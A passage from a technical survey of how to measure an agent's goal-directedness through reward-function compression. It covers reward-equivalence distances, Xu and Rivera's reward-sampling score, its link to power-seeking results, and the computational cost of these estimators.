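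EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. Most pairs of cells on the grid are not neighbours, and a learned reward may give an arbitrary value to a jump between them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes DARD, which uses the same formula but draws the next states from a model of the environment. This removes most of the impossible jumps, but one term still pairs a neighbour of s with a neighbour of s′, which can be three cells apart on the grid.

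Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, showed that this matters. In their example an agent moves around three states in a fixed cycle whatever it does. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions are therefore equivalent, but DARD puts them a positive distance apart. Their own family of distances removes redistribution as well as shaping. One of its canonical forms is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

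where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and S′ is the next state in the real environment. The result is the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than what the fixed policy would do on average.

STARC distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the STARC version with the same settings. *STARC* also gives the number of dimensions left after removing the redundancy as |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. On a 100-cell grid with four actions where the episode never ends, a reward on all triples of state, action and next state has 40,000 entries, which reduce to 300 independent numbers. Even at 1 bit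 each, those numbers would take more space than the 200-bit lookup table.

Canonical forms are therefore better suited to sorting candidates into classes than to measuring their length. An observer with a thousand candidate rewards could group those at distance zero from each other and count only the length of the shortest reward in each group. This is exact in small environments. In larger ones the observer has to estimate distances from samples, and sampling noise makes the estimates too large. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with an added second target and 1.38 for a random reward, so the order was right but no obvious threshold separated equivalent rewards from different ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also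 reports that STARC's value functions take considerably more computation than the averages in EPIC and DARD, and that DARD remains sensitive to transitions missing from the sample.

### Putting the prior on policies

An observer could also run the planner on each reward and assign the reward's weight to the resulting policy, which avoids classifying rewards. The observer then adds up the weights of all rewards that produce the same policy, for whatever reason. With a uniform prior over the hundred targets and a shared rule for ties, this gives a hundred policies at 6.6 bits each.

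The weights still have to come from a prior over rewards. Giving equal weight to every policy that is optimal for some reward would include every lookup table, and each would again take 200 bits to encode. The planner also has to run once for every candidate reward, and the zero reward needs a special rule. The merged classes are valid only for the environment in which the planner ran.

### When the environment changes

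Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, because the shaping terms telescope whatever the transition probabilities are. The cancellation does depend on the discount factor, so shaping terms that cancel at 0.9 do not fully cancel for an agent that discounts at 0.99.

Redistribution gives no such protection. Skalse and colleagues prove that any reward can be redistributed so that it stays equivalent in the old environment but has any chosen average rewards in the new one, for every state and action whose outcomes have changed. If someone installs a shortcut from cell 0 to cell 99, the old grid provides no information about the reward for using it. Gleave and colleagues give a simpler case with three states, where a user prefers A to B and B to C. A learned reward that ranks A first but C above B still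 sends the agent to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

The remedies also differ in whether they depend on the environment. EPIC doesn't, and Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of an optimal policy even under new dynamics. DARD and STARC use the transition probabilities, which makes them more accurate, but they lose that guarantee if the probabilities change. Shehab and colleagues also define equivalent reward machines relative to one labelled environment, so the smallest machine they find may not be equivalent to the true one in a different environment.

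In a fixed environment, this ambiguity doesn't affect a compression score, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour all predict the same actions and the score depends only on the length of the shortest. For example, if the agent that walks from cell 97 to cell 37 also values cell 0 at +1, the 14-bit reward for cell 37 alone predicts its walks as well as the true 22-bit reward. An observer who uses the shorter reward measures the compression correctly but misses the value the agent places on cell 0.

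The omission shows up if someone walls off cell 37, because the agent then heads for cell 0 and the 14-bit reward predicts nothing about the journey. Knowing about cell 0 saves at least 1 bit per step compared with random choice, so a single 16-step journey saves at least 16 bits, more than the extra 8 bits needed to include cell 0 in the reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. If an observer uses one reward to score all the data, the shortest reward that still predicts well is more likely to include parts of the goal that a single environment would not reveal.

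## What does the share of reward functions that favour a policy measure?

An observer can compute a prior over policies by running the planner on every candidate reward function and adding up the weights of those that produce each policy, but this is impractical with 3^100 candidates. Xu and Rivera instead sample reward functions at random and score a policy by how much more often the planner produces it from these samples than it would occur by chance.

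### Bits saved by a random reward

Xu and Rivera use three ways of drawing a policy. Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a random action in every state, so with |S| states and |A| actions every deterministic policy has probability 1/|A|^|S|. Uniform reward sampling (URS) gives every transition an independent random reward between −1 and 1 and then takes a policy that is optimal for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) first draws a number k at random, gives random rewards to k transitions, and leaves the others at zero. The score is

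G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = P(π | URS) · |A|^|S|

Other versions replace URS with USS in the numerator, or use a ratio that compares USS with URS. Xu and Rivera also allow for imperfect agents by letting the sampled policy fall short of optimal by a random amount.

A code based on UPS takes |S| log₂ |A| bits for any policy, which is the length of the lookup table. A code based on URS takes −log₂ P(π | URS) bits, which already includes the bits for the reward because P(π | URS) is a marginal likelihood. The difference, log₂ G(π), is the number of bits the observer saves by encoding the policy through a random reward. It is therefore a compression gain over the lookup table, which serves as the goal-free model.

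G averages exactly 1 over all policies, weighted equally, because the URS probabilities add up to 1. So at most one policy in 1,024 can save 10 or more bits. For g, Kosoy has only conjectured that high scores rarely arise by chance.

The choice between URS and USS matters a great deal for an agent with a simple goal. For the agent that heads for cell 37, with rewards on cells and a shared rule for ties, USS draws k = 1 with probability 1/100, cell 37 with probability 1/100, and a positive reward with probability 1/2. The policy therefore takes at most 14.3 bits, the same as in the sparse list and about 186 fewer than the 200-bit table.

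URS does much worse. Suppose every cell gets +1, 0 or −1 with equal probability. None of the 36 cells along the outer wall can have +1, because an agent there would then do better to bump into the wall forever than to go to cell 37. The chance that all 36 avoid it is (2/3)^36, so the policy takes at least 21 bits, three times as many as naming the cell. The true figure is probably far higher. If the agent moves vertically first, the figure is at most 139 bits, because the agent never enters the top or bottom row and each of those 20 cells can have either 0 or −1 without changing the policy. That gives at least 2^20 suitable reward functions out of 3^100. The saving is therefore somewhere between 61 and 179 bits. The exact number is hard to work out even on this small grid.

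### Replacing the count with a classifier

Xu and Rivera consider the probability P(π | URS) intractable to estimate directly. There are far too many rewards to enumerate, and a tiny change in a reward can change which policy is optimal. They get around this by turning the question round. Flip a coin, draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and train a classifier to guess which it was. Writing p for P(π | URS) and q for P(π | UPS), Bayes' rule gives

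P(URS | π) = ½p / (½p + ½q) = p / (p + q)

The probability of UPS is then q / (p + q), and dividing the probability of URS by this gives p / q, which is G. If a classifier assigns a 90% probability that a policy came from URS, the policy's score is 9, or 3.2 bits.

This only works for small savings. To report the 186 bits for cell 37, a classifier would have to output a probability that differs from 1 by about 2^(−186), and it could not learn to do that reliably from any training set. Xu and Rivera anticipate that the outputs might cluster near 0 or 1. They suggest a chain of baselines, such as multiplying the ratio of USS to URS by the ratio of URS to UPS, and propose an intermediate method that draws a random value for every state and then a reward consistent with those values. If each link could measure 10 bits, the grid agent would need about 19 links.

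If the classifier's inputs are summary features, they also leave out some information about the policy. For example, a classifier whose only input is the number of states in which the agent stays put must give the same score to all policies with the same number.

### A cone of rewards

The share has a simple geometry. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a policy π is optimal for a reward R on states exactly when, for every action a,

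(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities when the agent follows π and when it always takes action a. The expression (I − γP_π)^(−1) R is the list of state values under π. The inequality therefore means that in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high after π's action as after any other action. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) emphasises, these constraints are linear in the reward, and an observer can compute them from the environment and the policy alone. The 100-cell grid has 300 of them, one for each alternative action in each cell.

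Each inequality cuts the space of rewards in half through the origin. The rewards that satisfy all of them form a cone, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which inequalities it satisfies. The score depends on how much of the prior lies inside the cone. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example where the reward is a weighted sum of features and only two constraints on the weights matter, w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539 w₀. The cone they define holds 4.9% of the prior if both weights are uniform between −1 and 1, and 6.0% if all directions are equally likely.

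*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same set in terms of behaviour. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state, and the return is the sum of these entries weighted by the rewards. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces. If the agent can start in any state, the corners of this solid are the deterministic policies, and a policy's cone is the set of directions in which its corner sticks out furthest. A sharper corner has a wider cone. The share therefore measures how sharp the policy's corner is, which depends on the environment and not on the description length of any reward function.

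### Two states and four policies

The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". There are four deterministic policies, each with probability ¼ under UPS. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is then to go to the state with the higher reward and stay there. The two policies that can be best, one for each state, each have a share of one half, a G of 2 and a saving of 1 bit.

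The remaining two policies each have a share of zero. Always staying is optimal only if neither state is worth leaving for the other, which requires equal rewards. Always switching is also optimal only if the rewards are equal. The cone of reward functions that favour these policies is only a line, and a random draw has probability zero of landing on it.

Assigning rewards to transitions changes the result. There are now four random rewards, one for each action in each state. Always switching is optimal when, in both states, the discounted average of the two switching rewards exceeds the reward for staying. Always staying is optimal only if the two staying rewards are nearly equal, since otherwise the agent does better by moving once and then staying in the state with the higher staying reward.

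| Policy | Share, rewards on states | Share, rewards on transitions | Bits saved, rewards on transitions | Share, one random transition rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to state 1 and stay | 50% | 34.0% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Go to state 2 and stay | 50% | 34.0% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Always switch | 0 | 29.2% | 0.22 | 37.5% |
| Always stay | 0 | 2.9% | −3.1 | 12.5% |

In any finite environment, every deterministic policy has a positive share in the third column. A reward function that rewards the policy's own actions makes it strictly optimal, and small changes to that function don't alter this, so the cone of reward functions that favour the policy always has some volume. This is a milder form of the old observation that every policy is optimal for some reward function.

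The last column shows the sparsest case, in which a single transition has a random reward and ties are broken at random. Alternating for ever is now the most favoured policy, because the agent can keep collecting a reward for switching only if it keeps switching back. Alternating can therefore count as aimless or as the best-supported goal in this environment, depending only on what the rewards may attach to.

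The share also depends on the discount factor. At a discount factor of zero, the agent takes whichever action has the higher immediate reward, so with rewards on transitions all four policies have a share of ¼. Policies also have equal shares when there are more or fewer states. A completely short-sighted agent therefore saves no bits under URS, however well it maximises its reward. Xu and Rivera want such agents to score low, and argue loosely that they will. Their conclusion holds exactly at a discount factor of zero, although someone who wants to know whether a reward describes the agent may consider the low score a defect.

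### Choosing the prior chooses the score

An observer can choose a prior other than uniform rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, examine the same prior, but to predict what a demonstrator would do in a new environment when the observer knows only the demonstrations. They hold that an uninformative prior should make all deterministic policies equally likely. The uniform prior doesn't, because the cones of different policies take up different volumes of the cube of possible rewards. They call this a bias and construct priors that remove it.

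Under one of Lazzati and Metelli's priors, every deterministic policy would have a G of 1. They set out to eliminate the bias that Xu and Rivera treat as goal-directedness. The two positions are compatible, since one can want a neutral prior for prediction and still be interested in which policies a non-neutral prior favours. But a high score needs a defence of the prior behind it, and calling that prior "uniform" is a weak defence when a uniform prior over rewards and a uniform prior over policies give different results.

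A prior over reward functions can also be as biased as one likes. If it puts all its weight on a single reward function with a unique optimal policy, that policy gets the maximum score and every other policy gets zero. An observer has the same freedom in choosing a description language.

### Why favoured policies keep their options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had already studied this kind of share in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They call it optimality probability, the probability that a reward drawn from some distribution makes a given behaviour optimal. They also noticed that some behaviours, which they call dominated, can never be uniquely optimal when rewards are on states. One example is alternating between two states when the agent could instead stay in either one.

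The main results of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concern choices between two parts of an environment, one of which contains a copy of the other and further options. For most reward functions, the optimal choice is the part with more options. The paper defines the power of a state as the average, over random reward functions, of the best value the agent can obtain from that state, excluding the state's own reward and adjusting for the discount. It proves that optimal policies tend to move towards higher power in environments with suitable symmetries, which include many where something can shut the agent down.

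For example, suppose an agent can go left to a dead end, or right to a junction that leads to either of two other dead ends. If the three dead ends have independent random rewards and the agent cares about long-run reward, going right is better for two thirds of reward functions.

| Policy | Probability under UPS | Probability under URS | Bits saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go right, then to the first dead end | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.42 |
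| Go right, then to the second dead end | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.42 |
| Go left (with either choice at the junction) | 1/4 each | 1/6 each | −0.58 |

Going right scores 1 bit higher than going left. An agent that seeks the left dead end scores below a random policy, even though its goal is as simple as the other two and it pursues that goal perfectly. This is because the score counts how many reward functions would lead to a policy's behaviour, and fewer lead to going left. A policy that one very short reward function explains can therefore have a smaller share than a policy that thousands of long ones happen to favour.

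But power and the share are different quantities. In the two-state environment, the agent can reach either state from either state in one step, so both states have the same power and no action seeks more power than another. Yet with rewards on states, the scores range from 1 bit to minus infinity. Xu and Rivera add that a policy with a large share should be easy to retarget, meaning it stays optimal when the rewards are rearranged among the states. That seems to be a correct reading of the share, but it concerns how flexible the behaviour is, and a single-minded agent need not be flexible.

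### Ten thousand small environments

In their first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. They solved half of the MDPs for random rewards and assigned random policies to the other half. They then trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network with three layers of 64 units, to tell the halves apart.

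The study compared three sets of inputs. The first was the raw policy with the transition table and the discount factor. The second described where the policy leads, using the time the agent takes to enter a loop and the length of that loop, since an agent following a fixed rule in a deterministic environment must eventually repeat itself. The third came from research on power and included how many states the agent could reach directly from the states it visits, and whether it ends up staying in one state permanently.

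Staying put was the most predictive feature, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to the loop. Policies that stay put in many states were more likely to be random, while those that pass through well-connected states were more likely to be optimal for some reward function. Combining features raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and the neural network was no better than the logistic regression.

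The theory predicts these results. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, whereas an optimal one usually travels to a good loop. Xu and Rivera chose the power-seeking features because Turner and colleagues had shown that optimal policies have them, so the score's match with those features mainly confirms that optimal policies differ from random ones as expected. Xu and Rivera take the match as a sign that the score captures something about goals, but the result would have been the same whether or not one regards that difference as goal-directedness.

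The classifiers failed to separate USS from URS, which is a problem for the idea that sparsity supplies the missing preference for simple goals. They probably failed because the version of USS tested is not very sparse. The number of rewarded transitions is equally likely to be anything from one to all of them, so on average about half of the transitions have a reward.

### Where the signal disappeared

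Xu and Rivera also tried environments with less structure, in which each action leads to every state with a randomly drawn probability. They drew 10,000 reward functions, solved for the optimal policy of each, and found that the policies were spread almost evenly. The most common policy appeared between one and three times, and making the rewards sparser did not change this. They saw a similar but weaker effect in random deterministic environments.

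If these environments also had 10 states and 4 actions, there were 4^10, or about a million, possible policies. With a perfectly even distribution, 10,000 draws would give about 48 pairs of identical policies on average, and usually no triple. If optimal policies filled only a quarter of the space, so that each saved 2 bits, the draws would give about 190 pairs and two or three triples on average, and almost never four of a kind. A maximum of three identical policies is consistent with both cases. The experiment therefore rules out large savings for the typical optimal policy, but it would not have detected a saving of a bit or two out of 20.

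The sparsity result can't hold for the sparsest reward functions. If only one action in one state has a reward and that reward is positive, its size doesn't affect the optimal policy, so there are at most 40 such policies. Thousands of such draws would repeat each policy many times, so Xu and Rivera must have stopped well short of this extreme.

The even spread reflects the uniform prior more than it reflects goals. Take an agent in one of these unstructured environments that receives a reward only in state 7. Specifying the state takes 3.3 bits, and the planner derives the policy from the known transition probabilities. The lookup table takes 20 bits, so describing the policy by its goal saves almost 17 bits. Under URS the saving is about zero, because nearly every other policy is optimal for a similar number of random reward functions.

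### Taxi

The second experiment used Taxi, a standard task with 500 states and six actions in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them at a destination. Finding exactly optimal policies for many rewards takes more computation here, so Xu and Rivera approximated the sampling by training with Q-learning, which learns a table of action values by trial and error. They trained 50 tables on dense random rewards and 50 on rewards confined to 1% of the states, each for 10,000 episodes, and took the highest-valued action in each state as the policy. A graph neural network, which receives the environment as a graph of connected states, learned to distinguish the two sets with a test loss below 0.2.

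To find out what the classifiers had learned, Xu and Rivera applied them to policies from outside the training set:

- Agents trained on Taxi's own reward. The classifiers rated these as strongly URS, both against random policies and against sparse ones. The researchers had thought they might look sparse, since the main payoff comes only on delivery.
- Agents that also search ahead, using the trained tables as a guide. The ratings were about the same but less confident, and in classifiers with a higher loss they fell below those of the plain agents.
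- Agents whose "stay" actions the researchers had replaced with moves in about half the relevant states. These scored as more strongly URS than the intact agents, which surprised them.
- Agents with 70 to 80 actions altered so that they got stuck in loops. The ratings hardly changed, although the researchers expected them to fall.

They then swapped the actions in pairs, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. In Taxi's numbering this reverses every movement, so the taxi drives north wherever it used to drive south. The rating still didn't change. They concluded that the classifiers were responding to something like how often the policy stays in place, which they call evidence that the classifiers do not generalise properly.

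For the comparison with random policies, Xu and Rivera trained the Taxi agents for only ten episodes to avoid numerical problems, and elsewhere they call ten episodes a trivial amount of training. The classifiers rated these agents as strongly URS, and the rating persisted with longer training. An agent that has barely begun to learn the task can't have much of a goal of delivering passengers. But its table bears marks of Q-learning that a random policy lacks, and the classifiers may be detecting those. Xu and Rivera worried about this confound and mixed search-based policies into half of the training data to reduce it.

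The scale of the numbers is another reason for caution. The lookup table for Taxi takes 500 × log₂ 6, or about 1,290 bits. A classifier trained on a hundred policies can identify which of two groups a new policy resembles, but it can't distinguish a saving of 20 bits from one of 1,000.

### Consistency as an alternative test

The test with the stuck agents came from a different idea of coherence, which Xu and Rivera attribute to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. A policy is coherent over the long term in this sense if someone can assign values to states such that the policy always moves towards higher value, with no reward along the way. An agent that moves from state A to state B and back, when it could stay in either, fails the test because B would have to be worth both more and less than A. This is the "always switch" policy, which also has zero share under rewards on states.

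Without the ban on intermediate rewards, every policy would pass. The ban is also a strong assumption. Xu and Rivera trained a Taxi agent and measured how far its values departed from this condition, and the gap grew with training. This is unsurprising, since the task gives the taxi a reward of −1 for most steps.

An online discussion of the score produced a more detailed version of the test. For a stretch of the environment without rewards, an observer lists the exits the agent ever uses, then checks whether the agent takes a shortest path to its chosen exit, whether it prefers one exit to another by a fixed margin of steps, and whether these preferences form a consistent ranking. On the ten-by-ten grid, if an agent values cell 37 at 1 and cell 0 at ½, with a discount of 0.9, it should choose cell 0 only when cell 0 is at least seven steps nearer than cell 37. An agent that breaks this pattern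 in many cells has no fixed pair of values. This check needs no random rewards or classifier, but it gives a count of contradictions rather than a number of bits.

A participant in the same discussion suggested using the eigenvalues of the transition matrix to measure how quickly the agent settles into a steady state. This resembles the distance-to-loop feature but avoids one of its weaknesses. Under that feature, if doing nothing is the default action, an aimless agent looks as though it has reached a destination because it enters a loop at once.

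### Activations of a language model

In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera examined a neural network's internal activations instead of policies. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Meta's open language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version learned from its errors on every token, which they treat as a dense reward. Others learned from only one or ten random tokens per text, which they treat as a sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the versions by their internal activations.

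Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It correctly ranked the one-token model as most sparse, followed by the ten-token model and then the dense model. Its accuracy on the dense loss was above 70%. It also rated a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, as sparse with an accuracy of about 66%, a result they call tentative.

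The analogy with sparse rewards is loose because all the versions trained on the mathematics problems learned to imitate text, and leaving out most of the tokens changes how much the model learns from each example without giving it a simpler goal. The classifier reads activations, so it doesn't estimate a policy's probability under any sampling scheme, and its output isn't a code length even in principle. It may be detecting the training method, or only how much training changed the weights. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers could be overfitting to the fine-tuning process, and tested only one model.

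### Later work and a better prior

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated or extended these experiments. Lazzati and Metelli come closest in method.

Xu and Rivera mention the most natural fix, which is to replace sparsity with a simplicity prior on rewards. Sparsity has the same weakness as the sparse list, which needs a far longer description for "−1 per step until you arrive" than for "arrive at cell 37". If each reward had weight 2^(−L), where L is its length in a language that can express "every cell", the probability of a policy under this prior would be the marginal likelihood that Orseau and colleagues use, applied to a complete policy. The classifier trick would still work, since Bayes' rule doesn't depend on how the rewards were drawn. But the draws would concentrate on a few short rewards, so a classifier could do well by memorising their optimal policies.

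## What does it cost to compute these scores in large environments?

Most of the estimators run a planner, which takes up most of the computing time in a large environment. The total time depends on how long each planning problem takes and how many the method has to solve.

### Counting the planning problems

Value iteration, the standard planning algorithm for a known MDP, starts from a guess at the value of every state and improves it in sweeps. Each sweep computes the reward plus the discounted value of the next state for every state and action. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 states and four actions, so one sweep takes 40,000 updates. With a discount factor of 0.99, a thousand sweeps shrink the error in the starting guess by a factor of about 23,000. Solving for one reward function therefore takes 40 million updates, or 0.04 seconds on a processor that does a billion updates a second.

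With a simplicity prior, the observer would ideally do this for every reward program of up to L bits. A decodable language has at most 2^L such programs, by the Kraft–McMillan inequality. For L = 20, that is up to 1,048,576 planning problems and 4.2 × 10^13 updates, which would take about 12 hours. If every action could lead to any of the 10,000 states, each update would have to average over all of them, and the job would take 13 years.

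Each extra bit of description length doubles the work. In temporal logic, 20 bits are just enough to name one target cell on this grid. The formula for the key, the door and the lava takes 29 bits even with the tiles marked on the map. Searching all formulas up to that length would take about eight months, not counting the extra states needed to remember the key. A short record limits the search. Ten moves take only 20 bits to encode as random choices, so no reward with a description longer than 20 bits can have a positive compression gain.

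The next table compares the estimators on this grid, using round numbers for gradient steps and draws. Evaluating a fixed policy takes a quarter of the work of planning because it considers only one action in each state. The last row assumes the language of decision trees, in which "step toward the target column, then the target row" takes 38 bits on a grid of this size.

| Estimator | Main work | Time |
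| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal likelihood, four goals | 4 planning problems | 0.2 seconds |
| Marginal likelihood, all rewards up to 20 bits | about 1 million planning problems | 12 hours |
| MEG, known reward, 100 gradient steps | 100 planning problems and 100 policy evaluations | 5 seconds |
| MEG, neural reward, 10,000 gradient steps | 10,000 of each | 8 minutes |
| Reward sampling, 10,000 draws | 10,000 planning problems, plus training a classifier | 7 minutes |
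| Shortest policy, all trees up to 38 bits | up to 2^38 policy evaluations | 87 years |

The MEG search never reaches the best β when the agent is perfectly optimal, because that β is infinite. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score still converges. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, 25 gradient steps of size 1 bring the score to about 0.01 nats below its limit.

Ten thousand draws are enough to train a classifier, but too few to estimate how often random rewards produce one particular policy. For the agent that heads for cell 37 on the small grid, USS would need about 20,000 draws on average to produce the agent's policy once, and URS would need at least 2 million.

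When an environment is too large or too poorly known for value iteration, each planning problem requires a training run. Xu and Rivera trained a hundred Taxi policies using a million episodes in total. Their reinforcement learning experiments took about three hours on a laptop, and their language-model experiments used one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler must also recompute the optimal policy as it moves between candidate rewards. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) timed the sampler on gridworlds of increasing size, drawing 200 samples after 50 warm-up steps, and suggests that the sampler may be what limits the size of the environment.

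### What the shortcuts give up

The structure of an environment can greatly reduce the computation needed. On a deterministic grid, with or without walls, a search outward from the target finds every shortest route in about 40,000 operations, a thousand times fewer than value iteration. All 10,000 single-cell goals then take under a second. The method works only for goals of the form "reach this place".

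Gradient search over a neural reward replaces the list of programs with one network but gives only a lower bound on the unknown-reward score. For larger environments, MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the action values and returns by sampling, which makes even that bound approximate. They also warn that the calculation may be intractable in high dimensions. The network has no useful description length, so to get a compression gain, an observer would have to look for a short program that imitates it.

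Another shortcut is to search over action values instead of rewards. Going from a reward to its optimal values takes a thousand sweeps, but going back takes one:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

An algorithm can therefore propose a table of values, compute the probability of the agent's actions directly from it, and calculate the reward from it to apply the prior. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* samples this way. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a neural network that learns a Gaussian distribution over the values. This method, QVIRL, has to approximate the maximum in the formula above, because the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian.

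The approximations affect a score in bits. On 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells, 90% of the true rewards fell within QVIRL's 90% intervals, as they should. But its predicted action probabilities differed from the slow sampler's by an average total variation distance of 0.21, meaning that 21% of the probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. An older approximate method, from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a distance of 0.25, and only 52% of the true rewards fell within its 90% intervals.

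Searching over action values also works poorly with a simplicity prior. The ten-by-ten grid has 400 action values, and the reward "1 for arriving at cell 37" corresponds to a single point in that 400-dimensional space. Almost any other point corresponds to a reward with a different number in every cell, which takes far longer to write down. A search that moves smoothly through values would practically never land on a short reward, so the method loses the prior that the compression score depends on.

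Successor features reuse work across rewards. If every candidate reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a fixed policy's return is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. An observer can compute those totals once and then evaluate the policy under any of these rewards with a few multiplications. This gives the agent's own return, one of the two returns needed in each MEG step, because the agent's return under any reward on states depends only on how often it visits each state. The other return, that of the Boltzmann model, still requires planning because that policy changes with the reward. Goal-conditioned policies avoid this planning by using a single network that takes the goal as an input. The network can predict the actions for a new goal in one pass, but only for the kinds of goal it was trained on. Where the network plans badly, an observer will mistake its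 errors for the agent's.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, share computation across agents. They model many agents' action probabilities using k shared patterns, which each agent combines with its own weights. Once the designer chooses a convention for picking one reward from each equivalence class, the reward is a linear function of the logarithm of the policy, apart from a constant. They can therefore solve for k basic rewards and combine them, instead of solving once per agent. To keep this saving, they leave out a nonlinear correction, which they found had little or no effect on the recovered rewards.

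Their computing time grew as the number of agents to the power 0.21, so 128 agents took about 2.8 times as long as one, and the method was up to 13 times faster than handling each agent separately. But the reward is computed from a fitted policy and reproduces that policy, whatever it is, so in the original environment it can't predict better than behavioural cloning. A table of the reward is also about as long as a table of the policy. The low-rank structure shortens the description of the whole group, though. For 128 agents on a 100-cell grid with four actions, separate tables would need 38,400 numbers, while four shared patterns and their weights would need 1,712.

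The shortcut that takes the least compute is to use a short list of goals, like the four balloons. If the listed goals keep their original prior weights, leaving the others out can only make the code longer, so the observer may underestimate the compression gain but never overestimate it. Classifiers don't have this guarantee. Xu and Rivera take the steady ratings of their Taxi agents as a sign that briefly trained policies, which take little compute, are good enough to build a classifier, though the classifiers may be responding to traces of the training method.

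### What the observer needs access to

MEG needs no explicit causal model of the environment, but MacDermott and colleagues state that it requires the ability to run other policies there, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough. Reward sampling needs the agent's complete policy and a simulator in which the observer can train new agents on invented rewards.

An observer can compute a marginal likelihood from a record of states and actions, but still needs the transition probabilities or a simulator to compute the action values. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the simplest maximum-entropy formula for the probability of a whole trajectory holds only in deterministic environments. In CliffWorld, an observer who didn't know about the wind would mistake every gust-driven move towards the cliff for the agent's choice.

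Bajgar and colleagues relax this requirement. The formula that turns values into rewards holds for every action, so they can use transitions recorded under any policy, including a random one. With demonstrations alone, the method learns about rewards only where the demonstrator went. They argue that this loses much of the advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over cloning, since an observer needs to know the dynamics to draw conclusions about places the agent avoided. Tran and colleagues also need no model of the original environment, and an agent need not visit every state if other agents visit the ones it misses. However, they need the dynamics of any new environment in which they want to predict behaviour.

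### The largest runs

The largest of these environments by number of states comes from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which learned people's route preferences on road networks with hundreds of millions of states and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. It describes a trade-off between planners that return one best route with little compute and more compute-intensive ones that return probabilities. Computing a code length requires the probabilities, because a planner that returns a single route gives every other route a probability of zero.

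The largest run of a Bayesian method from 2025 or 2026 appears to be by Bajgar and colleagues, who trained QVIRL on the video games Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels. They used 20 demonstrations per game, and each observation has 28,224 numbers. A training run took about 20,000 iterations with 64 examples each.

The QVIRL policy scored 19.7 points in Pong, where the maximum is 21. It also predicted held-out expert actions much better than cloning did, with a log-likelihood of −2.1 against −14.8 in Pong and −5.2 against −18.7 in Space Invaders. These figures appear to be averages per action in nats. If so, none of the methods predicted the expert better than a uniform guess over each game's six actions, which would score −1.8. In that case, an agent trained on the inferred values can play Pong nearly perfectly even though those values save no bits in encoding the expert's moves.

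*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) handles records from a mixture of experts with different rewards, without fixing the number of rewards in advance. Its test environment was ObjectWorld, a standard gridworld benchmark. Tran and colleagues ran experiments with up to 128 agents in three domains, including a simulated recommender system.

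None of these recent runs penalized the length of the reward. QVIRL comes closest. Its training loss adds the code length of the actions to a measure of how far the learned distribution over rewards has moved from the prior. This second term is roughly the number of nats needed to send a reward to someone who has only the prior. But the prior in the gridworlds is an independent Gaussian for each state, so four rewarded corners take as many nats as four rewarded cells scattered at random. In the larger environments, the researchers also multiply this term by an adjustable weight, so the total is no longer a code length. The low-rank penalty in the work of Tran and colleagues and the prior over groups of experts in the Gibbs sampler limit how many different rewards there are, but not how complicated each one is. Researchers who do measure the size of a goal, as in the searches for reward machines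 and temporal-logic formulas, have worked on much smaller problems.

### What theory says about the cost

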